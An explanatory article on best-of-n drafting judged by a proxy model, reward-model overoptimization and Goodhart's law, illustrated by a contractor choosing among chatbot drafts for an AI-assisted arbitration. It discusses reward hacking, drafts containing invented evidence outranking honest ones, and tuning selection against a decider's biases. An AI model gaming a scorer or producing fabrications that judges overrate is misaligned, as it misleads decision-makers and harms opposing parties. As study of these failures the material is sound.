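# Best-of-n drafting against a proxy judge and the overoptimization of persuasive text

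## Choosing among many drafts with a model as judge

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. A program generates n answers to the same request, a scoring model scores each one, and the program keeps the answer with the highest score. Developers of AI systems have used the method since at least 2020 for summaries and answers to questions. Anyone with a chatbot can do a rough version by hand by asking for several drafts of a letter, asking which is best, and sending that one.

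The person who picks the best version of a summary usually wants the same thing as the person who reads it. But a party to a dispute or an applicant for a grant wants to win, and an AI system may now help decide the outcome. If the party or applicant uses a similar AI system to choose among drafts, this can improve the text, or it can merely select the draft that such systems overrate.

In an invented example, a building contractor finishes a job forty days late, blames the owner for delivering revised drawings late, and claims the extra cost of keeping a crew on site. The site diary shows that the late drawings caused twenty-five days of the delay, while a broken crane, which was the contractor's responsibility, caused the other fifteen. The dispute goes to an arbitrator who works with an AI system that reads both sides' papers and proposes an award. AAA-ICDR (2025), an American arbitration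 provider, has announced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction cases, with human arbitrators authorizing each outcome. The contractor has a chatbot write a position statement sixteen times from the same prompt, asks it to rate how persuasive each draft would be to an arbitrator, and submits the one with the highest rating.

### Sixteen drafts from one prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. An early draw affects everything after it, so one draft may open with the contract's delay clause and another with the day the drawings arrived.

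The drafts will differ, but perhaps not by much. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each at a temperature of 1.0. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest used various less common metaphors, such as sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and many of these answers came from five models that tended to give several metaphors at once. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

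Schaeffer and colleagues ran the test to challenge Jiang and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Artificial Hivemind* reported that answers from 25 models fell into just two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. They accept that the answers are concentrated, but object that some do fall outside the main clusters and that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. On either account, the contractor should probably expect most of the sixteen drafts to make the same main argument, with one or two exceptions. The percentages themselves don't carry over, though, because a metaphor is very different from a position statement. A contractor who wants more varied drafts can also ask for them, since changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of the answers.

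### How a model scores a text

The scoring model may be a reward model, which is a language model that its developers have trained to give any text a single number. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developers then adjust the model until the chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. If the two answers score a and b, the model's predicted probability that a person would choose the one scoring a is

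P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When two texts have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. The model is trained on people's choices, so if they tended to pick longer or more confident answers, the score can rise with length or confidence even when the content is no better.

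The contractor uses a simpler method, asking a chatbot to mark each draft out of ten. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It needs no special training, and the user can state the criteria in plain words, but the chatbot may not apply them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of such judges, cites work in which models often marked according to their own reading of the criteria instead of the instructions in the prompt. If the contractor asks how persuasive a draft is, the mark may therefore reflect how polished it is instead.

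A judge model can give a draft the same mark every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, found that judges with high consistency on repeated tests often had severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

Best-of-n selection chooses a draft solely by that mark. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the scoring model as a reranker, which sorts the writing model's outputs without changing the writing model itself. The same review warns that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins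 and that estimate is usually too high. Similarly, the draft at the top of the contractor's list is probably there both because it is good and because the chatbot has overrated it. Generating more drafts raises the chance of getting a better one, but also the chance that one contains whatever the chatbot overrates.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a campaign against rats in French colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail, assuming that a tail meant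 a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied Goodhart's law to best-of-n selection. Overoptimization occurs when further selection keeps raising the score but lowers the quality. In their simulated experiments, a large model stood in for the true judge of quality, and its ratings rose and then fell as selection increased. They also classified the possible causes using a scheme by Manheim and Garrabrant, which fits the contractor's drafts well.

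The mildest cause is noise. If the chatbot's mark is true quality plus random error, picking the draft with the highest mark partly selects for lucky errors, so the winning draft is worse than its mark suggests. Under simple assumptions about the noise, it is still better, on average, than a draft with a lower mark. *Embedded Agency* compares selecting on a noisy mark to picking basketball players by height alone.

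Rewarding length can do more damage. If longer answers were better throughout the scorer's training data, where they ran to a page or two at most, the scorer may still reward extra length at ten pages, where it no longer helps anyone. Gao and colleagues think failures like this, in which selection pushes text outside the range where the measure worked, mostly explain why quality eventually fell in their experiments. Length may also have correlated with quality in the training data only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding raises the score without adding information. Their remaining category is deliberate manipulation of the scorer by the model that writes. The researchers judged their models too weak for this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

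El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A contractor choosing among many drafts would only waste drafts in the weak case, but in the strong case would end up with a worse statement than the first draft.

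### The chatbot's mark, the arbitrator's verdict and the right award

One draft could be better than another in three ways. It could score higher with the proxy judge, the model that the drafting party uses to score its own work. It could do better with the deciding judge, the model or person whose verdict the party wants to win. Here, the deciding judge is the arbitrator together with the AI system that proposes the award. Or the draft could have more merit, which is whatever the verdict ought to reflect.

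The right award in this dispute is payment for twenty-five days. No draft can change that, because the crane broke down before anyone wrote one. But drafts do differ in merit, meaning how well they would lead a careful reader, with the diary at hand, to the figure of twenty-five.

Suppose draft 4 goes through the diary day by day and claims twenty-five days. Draft 11 confidently claims all forty, cites the contract in every paragraph and doesn't mention the crane. The chatbot gives draft 4 a seven and draft 11 a nine, and the contractor submits draft 11.

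If the arbitrator's system checks each claim against the diary, it will catch the claim about the crane. It may then discount the rest of the statement too and propose fifteen days instead of the twenty-five that draft 4 would have brought. The contractor would lose those ten days because the proxy judge and the deciding judge disagreed.

Suppose instead that the arbitrator's system overrates confident prose as the chatbot does, and proposes thirty-eight days. The two judges then share an error in the same direction, and the owner pays the contractor for thirteen days too many. When a verdict awards public money, the public bears the cost of such an error.

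A contractor who learns that the chatbot's judgments differ from those of the arbitrator's system has a selfish reason to stop relying on the chatbot, but if the contractor learns that the two share a weakness, the selfish choice is to generate more drafts.

Gao and colleagues made much the same distinction. Their experiments measure the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but they point out that their set-up does not capture the further mismatch between those labels and what people want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people giving the feedback were in effect the deciding judge, and the hand learned to exploit their error. Gao and colleagues also mention that results from a simulation might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another, and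 that correlation is the main worry for the owner in this dispute.

How often a proxy judge and a deciding judge err on the same cases is hard to guess from general principles. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judge models fine-tuned on human ratings inherit the raters' biases, so two models that learned from similar raters could easily share biases. Their accuracy alone doesn't show how much their errors overlap, because two judges that are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same fifth of the cases or on entirely different ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judge models, therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as something to measure separately from accuracy.

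### When selection becomes gaming

The owner might well accuse the contractor of gaming the process after learning about the sixteen drafts. There are at least three ways to test that accusation, and they can give different results for the same statement.

One possible test for gaming is whether merit falls as n rises. Khalaf and colleagues give a similar formal definition of reward hacking, in which selection beyond some threshold lowers true quality on average while the proxy score keeps climbing. They also list other patterns, in which quality improves throughout, declines from the start, or dips and then recovers. A contractor might therefore pass the test with sixteen drafts and fail it with two hundred, or pass with any number. The test can be run as an experiment, but it describes a procedure over many runs and cannot show that one particular statement is gaming. It also misses cases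 where selection only adds a confident tone that gives a careful reader no information, because merit stays level even when the award goes up by ten days.

A test that would catch that counts selection as gaming when most of the extra award it wins from the deciding judge is error. Suppose the correct award is twenty-five days, an ordinary draft would have led the arbitrator to award twenty, and the selected draft leads to thirty-eight. Five of the eighteen extra days correct an award that would have been too low, but the other thirteen are an error in the contractor's favour, so the selection is gaming. If the selected draft had led to twenty-eight days, only three of the eight extra days would have been error, and the selection would not have counted as gaming.

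The distinction between improvement and gaming comes from research on how people adapt to automated decisions. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who hear of this contribute more. If contributing makes them more skilled, they have improved; if it only changes the company's prediction, they have gamed it. Under a strict application of that definition, all advocacy in a legal dispute would count as gaming, because redrafting doesn't change what the owner owes. One way around this is to count the days that bring the award closer to the right figure as legitimate.

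Later work also allows for mixtures of manipulation and improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) puts both in a single model, where the line between them depends on the decision rule in use. A redraft could thus mostly correct the error of an arbitrator who undervalues terse claims, but mostly introduce error when another arbitrator reads it. To tell which happened, someone has to know both the right award and what the arbitrator would have done with an ordinary draft, and hardly anyone knows both outside an experiment.

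The remaining test uses only the contractor's records to check whether the chosen draft makes claims that the contractor could not support. Draft 11 fails, whatever any judge thinks of it, because it attributes all forty days of delay to the drawings and the diary contradicts this. Selection matters here because an unsupported claim has sixteen chances to appear in sixteen drafts, and a chatbot judging without the diary has no basis for marking it down. But a draft could pass by stating that the drawings came late and that the job finished forty days late, which are both true, and leaving the arbitrator to infer that the drawings caused the whole delay. That draft might still win most of the fifteen days that the contractor doesn't deserve.

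People disagree about which of these tests matters, partly because advocates have always revised for their audience. A lawyer tries an opening on colleagues and drops an argument the judge is known to dislike, and few people would call that gaming. Someone who thinks of the sixteen drafts in the same way will tend to see them as ordinary preparation done quickly, and will object only to unsupported claims. An arbitration service that has to answer for its awards has more reason to care how many of the extra days are due to error, even if every sentence in the statement is true.

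Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the label "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and co-authors, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a rule used to make decisions about them. A contractor with a sound claim and clumsy prose could make the same argument about an AI arbitrator that rewards polish. The owner could reply that a lawyer's colleagues are few and have their own opinions, whereas the contractor's chatbot may share the blind spots of the system that proposes the award, and will score two hundred drafts as easily as sixteen.

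## What the mathematics of selection predicts

The harm the contractor risks by picking the top-rated draft depends on how strongly the contractor selects and what kind of errors the chatbot makes. Mathematics gives a nearly exact measure of the strength of selection and can show what follows from a given kind of error, but not which kinds a real chatbot makes.

### How much pressure n drafts apply

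Every statement the chatbot might write from the contractor's prompt can be ranked by its proxy score. A statement's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the chatbot's output that scores no higher. A single draft is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n drafts ranks below u when all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The best draft's rank therefore has a probability density of n·u^(n−1), while an unselected draft's rank has a density of 1 everywhere.

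The ratio of the two densities shows how much more likely selection has made a draft. At the very top of the line a draft becomes n times as likely, and no draft gains more than that. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among the winners. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among winners, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula does not depend on the judge, so choosing the best of sixteen drafts applies 1.84 nats of pressure whether the judge rewards accuracy or only length.

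| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring one fresh draft, at most | Expected highest of n standard normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 95% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | – |

Each percentage is the probability that the best of the contractor's n drafts outscores one fresh draft. All n + 1 drafts are equally likely to score highest, so that probability is n/(n + 1), and ties can only lower it. The last row is the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Pressure grows slowly with n. Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 takes more than sixty times as many drafts but only roughly triples the KL divergence.

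Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the better answer's probability, from a half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The two differ because a large batch mostly contains repeats, and choosing among identical answers changes nothing. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny as long as repeats are unlikely. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at about twenty answers.

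Two position statements will hardly ever match word for word, so the formula should be nearly exact for the contractor's drafts as whole texts, but their arguments do repeat. If half the drafts open with the contract's delay clause and half with the late drawings, selection can shift the choice of opening by at most 0.69 nats, however large n is. At n = 1,000, at least 5.2 of the 5.9 nats must therefore come from changes in wording and other details. If the drafts all make much the same case, the contractor is selecting mostly on style.

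Instead of fixing n in advance, someone might keep asking for new drafts until the chatbot gives one a nine. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat" and show that its KL divergence is log(1/w), where w is the chance that a single draft meets the threshold. If one draft in ten earns a nine, the contractor will need ten drafts on average, and the KL divergence will be 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for picking the best of exactly ten.

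KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing selection with training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the writing model, produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the score, which increases divergence but not reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

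### When the errors are ordinary noise

The simplest assumption about the chatbot's errors is that merit and proxy score follow a joint normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, across drafts. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average draft, a draft that scores s has an expected merit of ρ·s, where ρ is the correlation between score and merit. The winner's expected merit is then

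merit gain = ρ × expected highest of n standard normal scores.

If the chatbot's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the draft it scores highest out of sixteen is, on average, 0.88 standard deviations better than an average draft. With a thousand drafts, the gain is 1.62. Each extra draft adds less, but as long as the correlation is positive, more drafts always help on average, however noisy the scores are.

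The winner's score still overstates its merit. According to Gao and colleagues, when a score equals merit plus independent noise, the share of the winner's lead that reflects merit is the variance of merit divided by the sum of the two variances. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts scores about 2.50 points above average but is only 1.25 points better than average. The formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

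Noise of this kind can't make quality fall, but quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

### When both judges make the same error

The analysis so far has left out the deciding judge, so this example adds it, using invented numbers. Merit has a variance of 1 across drafts. Both judges also reward something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, and this shared bias has a variance of 1 too. Each judge adds private noise with a variance of 0.5. The proxy judge's score therefore has a total variance of 2.5, 2 of which it shares with the deciding judge's score.

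If the contractor submits the best of sixteen drafts, the deciding judge's score rises by (2/√2.5) × 1.77, or about 2.23 points, half from merit and half from bias. The proxy judge's own score rises by 2.79. The difference of 0.56 is noise in the proxy's scoring that doesn't affect the deciding judge's score.

Now suppose that each judge is as inaccurate as before but the two share no error. Selection still raises merit by 1.12 points, but the deciding judge's score rises by 1.12 instead of 2.23. Testing either judge against the right answers would give the same result in both cases, a correlation of 0.63 between score and merit. The building's owner would still see a large difference, because shared error doubles the contractor's advantage without improving the statement's merit.

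In this model, the gain splits between merit and bias in the same proportions at any n. A thousand drafts would raise the deciding judge's score by about 4.1 points, still half merit and half bias. If gaming means that merit falls, the contractor therefore isn't gaming at any n. If gaming means that most of the gain is error, the result is borderline at any n, and even choosing between two drafts would count as gaming if the shared bias had a slightly larger variance than merit. The model therefore gives no safe number of drafts, because the split depends on the size of the shared bias relative to merit.

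### One fabrication in two hundred drafts

Merit can fall if the drafts with the very highest scores are bad ones. Another illustrative calculation shows how few of them it takes.

Suppose one draft in 200 contains an impressive fabrication, say an invented letter in which the owner accepts blame for the whole delay. The chatbot doesn't have the case file and always ranks such a draft first. Its merit is −3, three standard deviations below an ordinary draft. For all other drafts the proxy score is merit plus an equal amount of noise, as in the normal case. The expected merit of the winner is then

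(chance of no fabrication among n) × 0.71 × (expected highest normal score) − 3 × (chance of at least one).

| Drafts (n) | Chance that the winner is a fabrication | Expected merit, one fabrication in 200 | Expected merit, one in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 39% | −0.11 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −2.96 | 0.21 |

When one draft in 200 contains a fabrication, expected merit peaks near sixteen drafts, and by a hundred the winner is worse on average than a draft picked at random. When the rate is one in 2,000, the peak moves to around a hundred drafts. In both cases, the winner's proxy score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows.

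The averages don't show how much results would differ between contractors. At sixteen drafts, 92% of them would get an honest statement that is better than usual, and the other 8% would submit an invented letter. A contractor who tried the method a few times and checked the results would probably conclude that it works.

A normal accuracy test would probably miss the problem as well. When no drafts contain fabrications, the chatbot in this example ranks a random pair in the wrong order 25% of the time. If one draft in 200 contains a fabrication, that rises to just under 26%, because few pairs include such a draft. Best-of-n selection is affected much more, since it can make a rare draft up to n times as likely to be submitted.

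If the arbitrator's system believes the invented letter too, the contractor's result keeps improving as merit collapses.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect, and heavy tails

Gao and colleagues adopted Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, which names each cause of Goodhart's law. These causes behave differently in the calculations.

The normal case is regressional Goodhart. Padding that raises the score without adding information is causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expect it to look much like the regressional kind in practice, where part of the rise in score brings no improvement in quality, but quality doesn't fall. The fabrications are an example of extremal Goodhart, which lowers quality once selection reaches far enough beyond ordinary drafts.

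In adversarial Goodhart, the writing model manipulates the judge. The calculation above treats the chatbot's fabrication rate as fixed, but a model that had learned which fabrications get selected might produce them more often. If the rate rose from one in 2,000 to one in 200, a contractor who had settled on a hundred drafts would go from nearly the best possible result to one worse than with no selection.

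Very large errors can cause a downturn without any fabrication. A heavy-tailed error is one whose extreme values are far more common than a normal distribution would allow. Suppose that one draft in 200 gets an enormous, undeserved bonus from the chatbot, that these drafts are otherwise no better or worse than average, and that the bonuses vary so widely in size that merit has no influence on which of them wins. By the same arithmetic, the winner's expected merit reaches about 1.25 near forty drafts, then falls to almost zero at a thousand, whereas with fabrications it becomes negative. The contractor has wasted the extra drafts and ends up with a statement of average quality, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe.

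Limiting the KL divergence doesn't reliably prevent this. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which showed that training with a KL penalty can still lead to reward hacking when the errors are heavy-tailed.

### When merit has a single peak

If merit rises to one peak and then falls, increasing n until the results get worse is a fairly easy way to find the best number of drafts. If there are several peaks, this method could stop at the wrong one.

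Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average merit under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They predict which pattern occurs from the two ends of the proxy's ranking. If merit increases with proxy score among the lowest-scoring drafts but decreases with it among the highest-scoring, average merit should rise and later fall. If merit increases with proxy score at both ends, average merit should rise throughout.

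The theorem as printed covers any merit function that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose a contractor's chatbot produces drafts whose merit at rank u is u − 0.8u^5 + 0.2u^50. Merit then increases with rank at both ends of the range but dips shortly before the top. With n drafts, the winner's average merit is n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 5) + 0.2n/(n + 50), which reaches 0.46 at three drafts, falls to 0.35 near 46 and then climbs towards 0.40.

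As n grows, the average merit of the selected draft can't switch between rising and falling more often than merit does along the proxy's ranking. So if merit rises with rank and then falls once, average merit has at most one peak. The fabrication example meets this condition, because merit rises through 99.5% of the ranking and then drops.

### Selecting less greedily

Khalaf and colleagues propose to hedge, that is, to rely on the proxy score only as far as it remains useful. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of drafts with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the n at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower true quality. For best-of-n, that is where the average of

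merit × (1/n + log u)

among the winners equals zero. The term in brackets is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. At sixteen drafts the dividing line is the 94th percentile, so a slight increase in n shifts probability from drafts below that line to drafts above it. The right place to stop is where this shift no longer pays.

The same algorithm can tune a gentler method, soft best-of-n, which picks each draft with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score) instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the chatbot gives draft 11 a nine and each of the other fifteen a seven. At λ = 0, all sixteen have the same chance. At λ = 1, draft 11 goes to the arbitrator a third of the time, and at λ = 3, about 96% of the time. A low λ gives up some of the benefit of a good score for some protection against a bad one. A third method, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of drafts at random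 around a chosen average, so the average is the only setting to tune.

Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy score equal to the true score for all but the top 5%, where true quality fell as the proxy score rose. From about fifty drafts onward, average true quality was 10% higher with well-tuned soft selection than with plain best-of-n. Because the researchers built in the flaw, the test shows what hedging can do against a known kind of error, but not how common such errors are.

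HedgeTune's weak point is its need for true scores. Khalaf and colleagues say a one-time calibration is enough and suggest that a stronger but more expensive model could supply the scores. But if that model's scores are biased toward confident prose, as the chatbot's are, HedgeTune will count the bias as quality. In the shared-error example, it would set no limit on the number of drafts, because merit plus shared bias keeps rising with n. Even calibration against true merit would help the contractor only if the contractor wanted merit. A contractor with access to the arbitrator's system could use the same algorithm to find the number of drafts that wins the most days.

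### Is best-of-n a poor method?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n makes good use of an imperfect score, even when n is well chosen. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) summarizes the case against it, which Huang and colleagues, including Block, made in 2025. They assumed that the proxy's scores are close to the true ones on ordinary drafts, as measured by average squared error, and asked how good the selected draft would be on average. By that standard, best-of-n falls short of what is achievable. They proposed a more complicated method that penalizes drafts the writing model was unlikely to produce, but in practice well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better, either in quality or in the number of drafts it needed.

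Sriraman and Block think the theory used the wrong measure of success. They doubt that an answer has a true numerical score, because reward models learn from comparisons. They therefore use the win rate, which is how often the selected draft is better than an ordinary one. They measure the proxy's error by ε, roughly the share of pairs of ordinary drafts that the proxy puts in the wrong order.

Their main result limits how far best-of-n can fall short of some better way of writing. One part of the limit is proportional to n·ε·log(1/ε) and grows with the number of drafts, because selection can magnify the proxy's errors up to n times. The other part shrinks as n grows and reflects the chance that a small batch contains nothing good enough. When n is chosen to balance the two, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, at least among methods that only generate drafts and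 score them. This is a worst-case result. Every such method has cases where it can do no better than the limit, but another method may still beat best-of-n in a particular case.

The fabrication example shows why the choice of measure matters. With a hundred drafts and a fabrication rate of one in 200, the winner's average merit is below that of an unselected draft, yet the winner is still better than an ordinary draft about 56% of the time. The win rate counts an invented letter as one loss whether the contractor loses three days or the whole case because of it, whereas the average reflects how much the contractor loses.

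For the contractor, the average seems the more relevant measure, because an arbitrator awards days and there is a right number of days whether or not anyone can compare two statements. Win rate fits better where a funder ranks applications and pays for the top few. Sriraman and Block's results support treating the two measures separately. They prove that a small error in pairwise comparisons gives no general guarantee about average quality, and they show that Huang and colleagues' method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, although Sriraman and Block make a fair case that "suboptimal" was too harsh a label for a method that people mostly judge by comparisons.

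Both sides accept that best-of-n goes wrong when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose generating many drafts and submitting one at random from the top slice, such as the top ten out of 160. Selecting from the top sixteenth can't make any draft much more than sixteen times as likely, however many drafts the contractor generates. If one draft in 200 contains a fabrication, about 8% of the top sixteenth will, and expected merit settles at about 1.06 as the number of drafts grows, slightly above the 0.92 from an ordinary best of sixteen. But someone still has to choose the size of the slice, and if the contractor picked from the top 200th instead, nearly every submission would contain an invented letter.

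### A judge with the wrong answer in mind

The best number of drafts can also be finite without rare disasters, if the judge favours the wrong answer. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a model in which each draft and the truth are numbers, and the judge prefers drafts close to a number of its own. More drafts always reduce the error when the judge's number is near the truth, but when it is far off, the error can fall at first and then rise.

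Some invented figures for the building dispute illustrate this. The right answer is twenty-five days. Suppose the chatbot writes cautiously, and its drafts argue for twenty days on average with a standard deviation of five, but as a judge it scores claims higher the closer they are to thirty-eight. With a single draft, the typical error (the root mean square) is about 7.1 days. The best of five argues for about twenty-six days, with an error of 3.4. The best of sixteen argues for about twenty-nine, with an error of 4.7. The best of a hundred argues for over thirty-two, with an error of 7.8, slightly worse than without selection. The judge's bias at first offsets the writer's caution, but with more drafts it pushes the winning claim too far above twenty-five.

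Halder and Pehlevan find something similar for soft selection. Choosing among drafts almost at random wastes the judge's information, while strict selection exaggerates the judge's mistakes, so for a fixed number of drafts an intermediate degree of strictness can be best. A stronger judge justifies stricter selection. The ideal judge for soft selection leans slightly past the truth, away from the writing model's usual error, rather than matching the truth exactly, because a soft choice only goes part of the way towards what the judge scores highest.

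If the judge scores drafts against the truth and always picks the top one, the squared error in the model falls as the inverse square of the number of drafts, so doubling the drafts cuts it to a quarter. That rate holds only if drafts near the truth are reasonably common, and the advantage of more drafts weakens on harder tasks.

Halder and Pehlevan also tested real language models on school-level mathematics problems with known answers. With a weak general-purpose judge, accuracy peaked at a finite number of answers. With a specialized judge that checked each step of the reasoning, the error fell almost continuously as the number of answers grew. They describe this as qualitative support for the theory, since none of the theory's quantities can be measured directly in a real judge.

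## Experiments with a simulated ground truth

The calculations so far used invented biases and fabrication rates. Finding where merit peaks for a real scoring model requires judging the merit of far more drafts than people could read at a reasonable cost. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, called the gold model, instead of people. They treated its score for an answer as the answer's true quality, so a computer could measure merit for as many drafts as it could generate.

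### A large model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers to everyday instructions and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and they kept back a tenth for testing. On the rest they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also tried two smaller proxies but excluded them for doing little better than chance.

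A writing model with 1.2 billion parameters then produced a large pool of answers to each prompt. For every n up to the size of the pool, the researchers worked out which of n answers a proxy would score highest and what score the gold model gave that answer. As n grew, the average gold score rose, flattened and fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Lambert, who teaches the result in a course, notes that the gold score starts to fall at a higher n when the proxy is larger.

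With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score follows the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over an unselected answer, in standard deviations of the gold score, and α and β are two numbers to fit for each proxy. Gao and colleagues guessed this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. Only afterwards did they run the experiment with 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any gentle hump after the fact, so the advance prediction is better evidence than the original fit.

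The calculation for ordinary noise helps explain the shape. In that calculation, the winner's merit was ρ times the expected highest of n standard normal scores, which is close to 1.3d for any n from 2 to 1,000. Ordinary noise alone would therefore give a straight line, with α at about 1.3ρ and β at zero. A noisier proxy has a smaller α, and β measures how quickly the proxy goes wrong as selection reaches more unusual answers. Gao and colleagues give a similar interpretation, linking α to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

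### From the peak to a number of drafts

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the selected answer is worse than a random one. The KL divergence at the peak is d², or α²/(4β²). Since KL is close to log n − 1 for more than a few drafts, the best number of drafts is roughly

n ≈ e^(1 + α²/(4β²)).

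Gao and colleagues plot the fitted values of α and β but don't print them, and the exponential makes it risky to read them off the plot. The table therefore uses invented values. Both proxies have an α of 1, but β is 0.4 for the small proxy and 0.2 for the large one.

| Drafts (n) | Gain with the small proxy | Gain with the large proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
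| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | −0.84 | 1.16 |

The small proxy's peak is at about 12 drafts and the large one's is at about 1,400. Halving β doubles the height of the peak but multiplies the best number of drafts by more than a hundred. A 10% error in reading α/β from a plot could put the large proxy's peak anywhere from about 430 to 5,200 drafts.

The peak is broad, which makes n easier to choose. With the small proxy, any number from 5 drafts to 30 gives more than 90% of the best possible gain. A contractor with a judge like that would lose little of the gain by stopping at five drafts but nearly all of it by going on to a thousand. The contractor couldn't see this loss in the chatbot's marks, because they keep rising throughout. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for how the proxy's score rises.

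### Peaks in later experiments

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a smaller experiment with public models in which selection also helped at first and then did harm, even though the proxies were weak judges. Proxies trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons had average rank correlations with the gold model of only 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36.

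Researchers can also measure the peak as a number of drafts by using questions with checkable answers, where merit means correctness. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, applied thirteen reward models to five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. Accuracy rarely fell as the number of drafts grew. Six models gave their highest scores to answers that were worse than average, and all six did so on programming problems. With one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two drafts and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, and at 32 drafts accuracy was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with a random pick.

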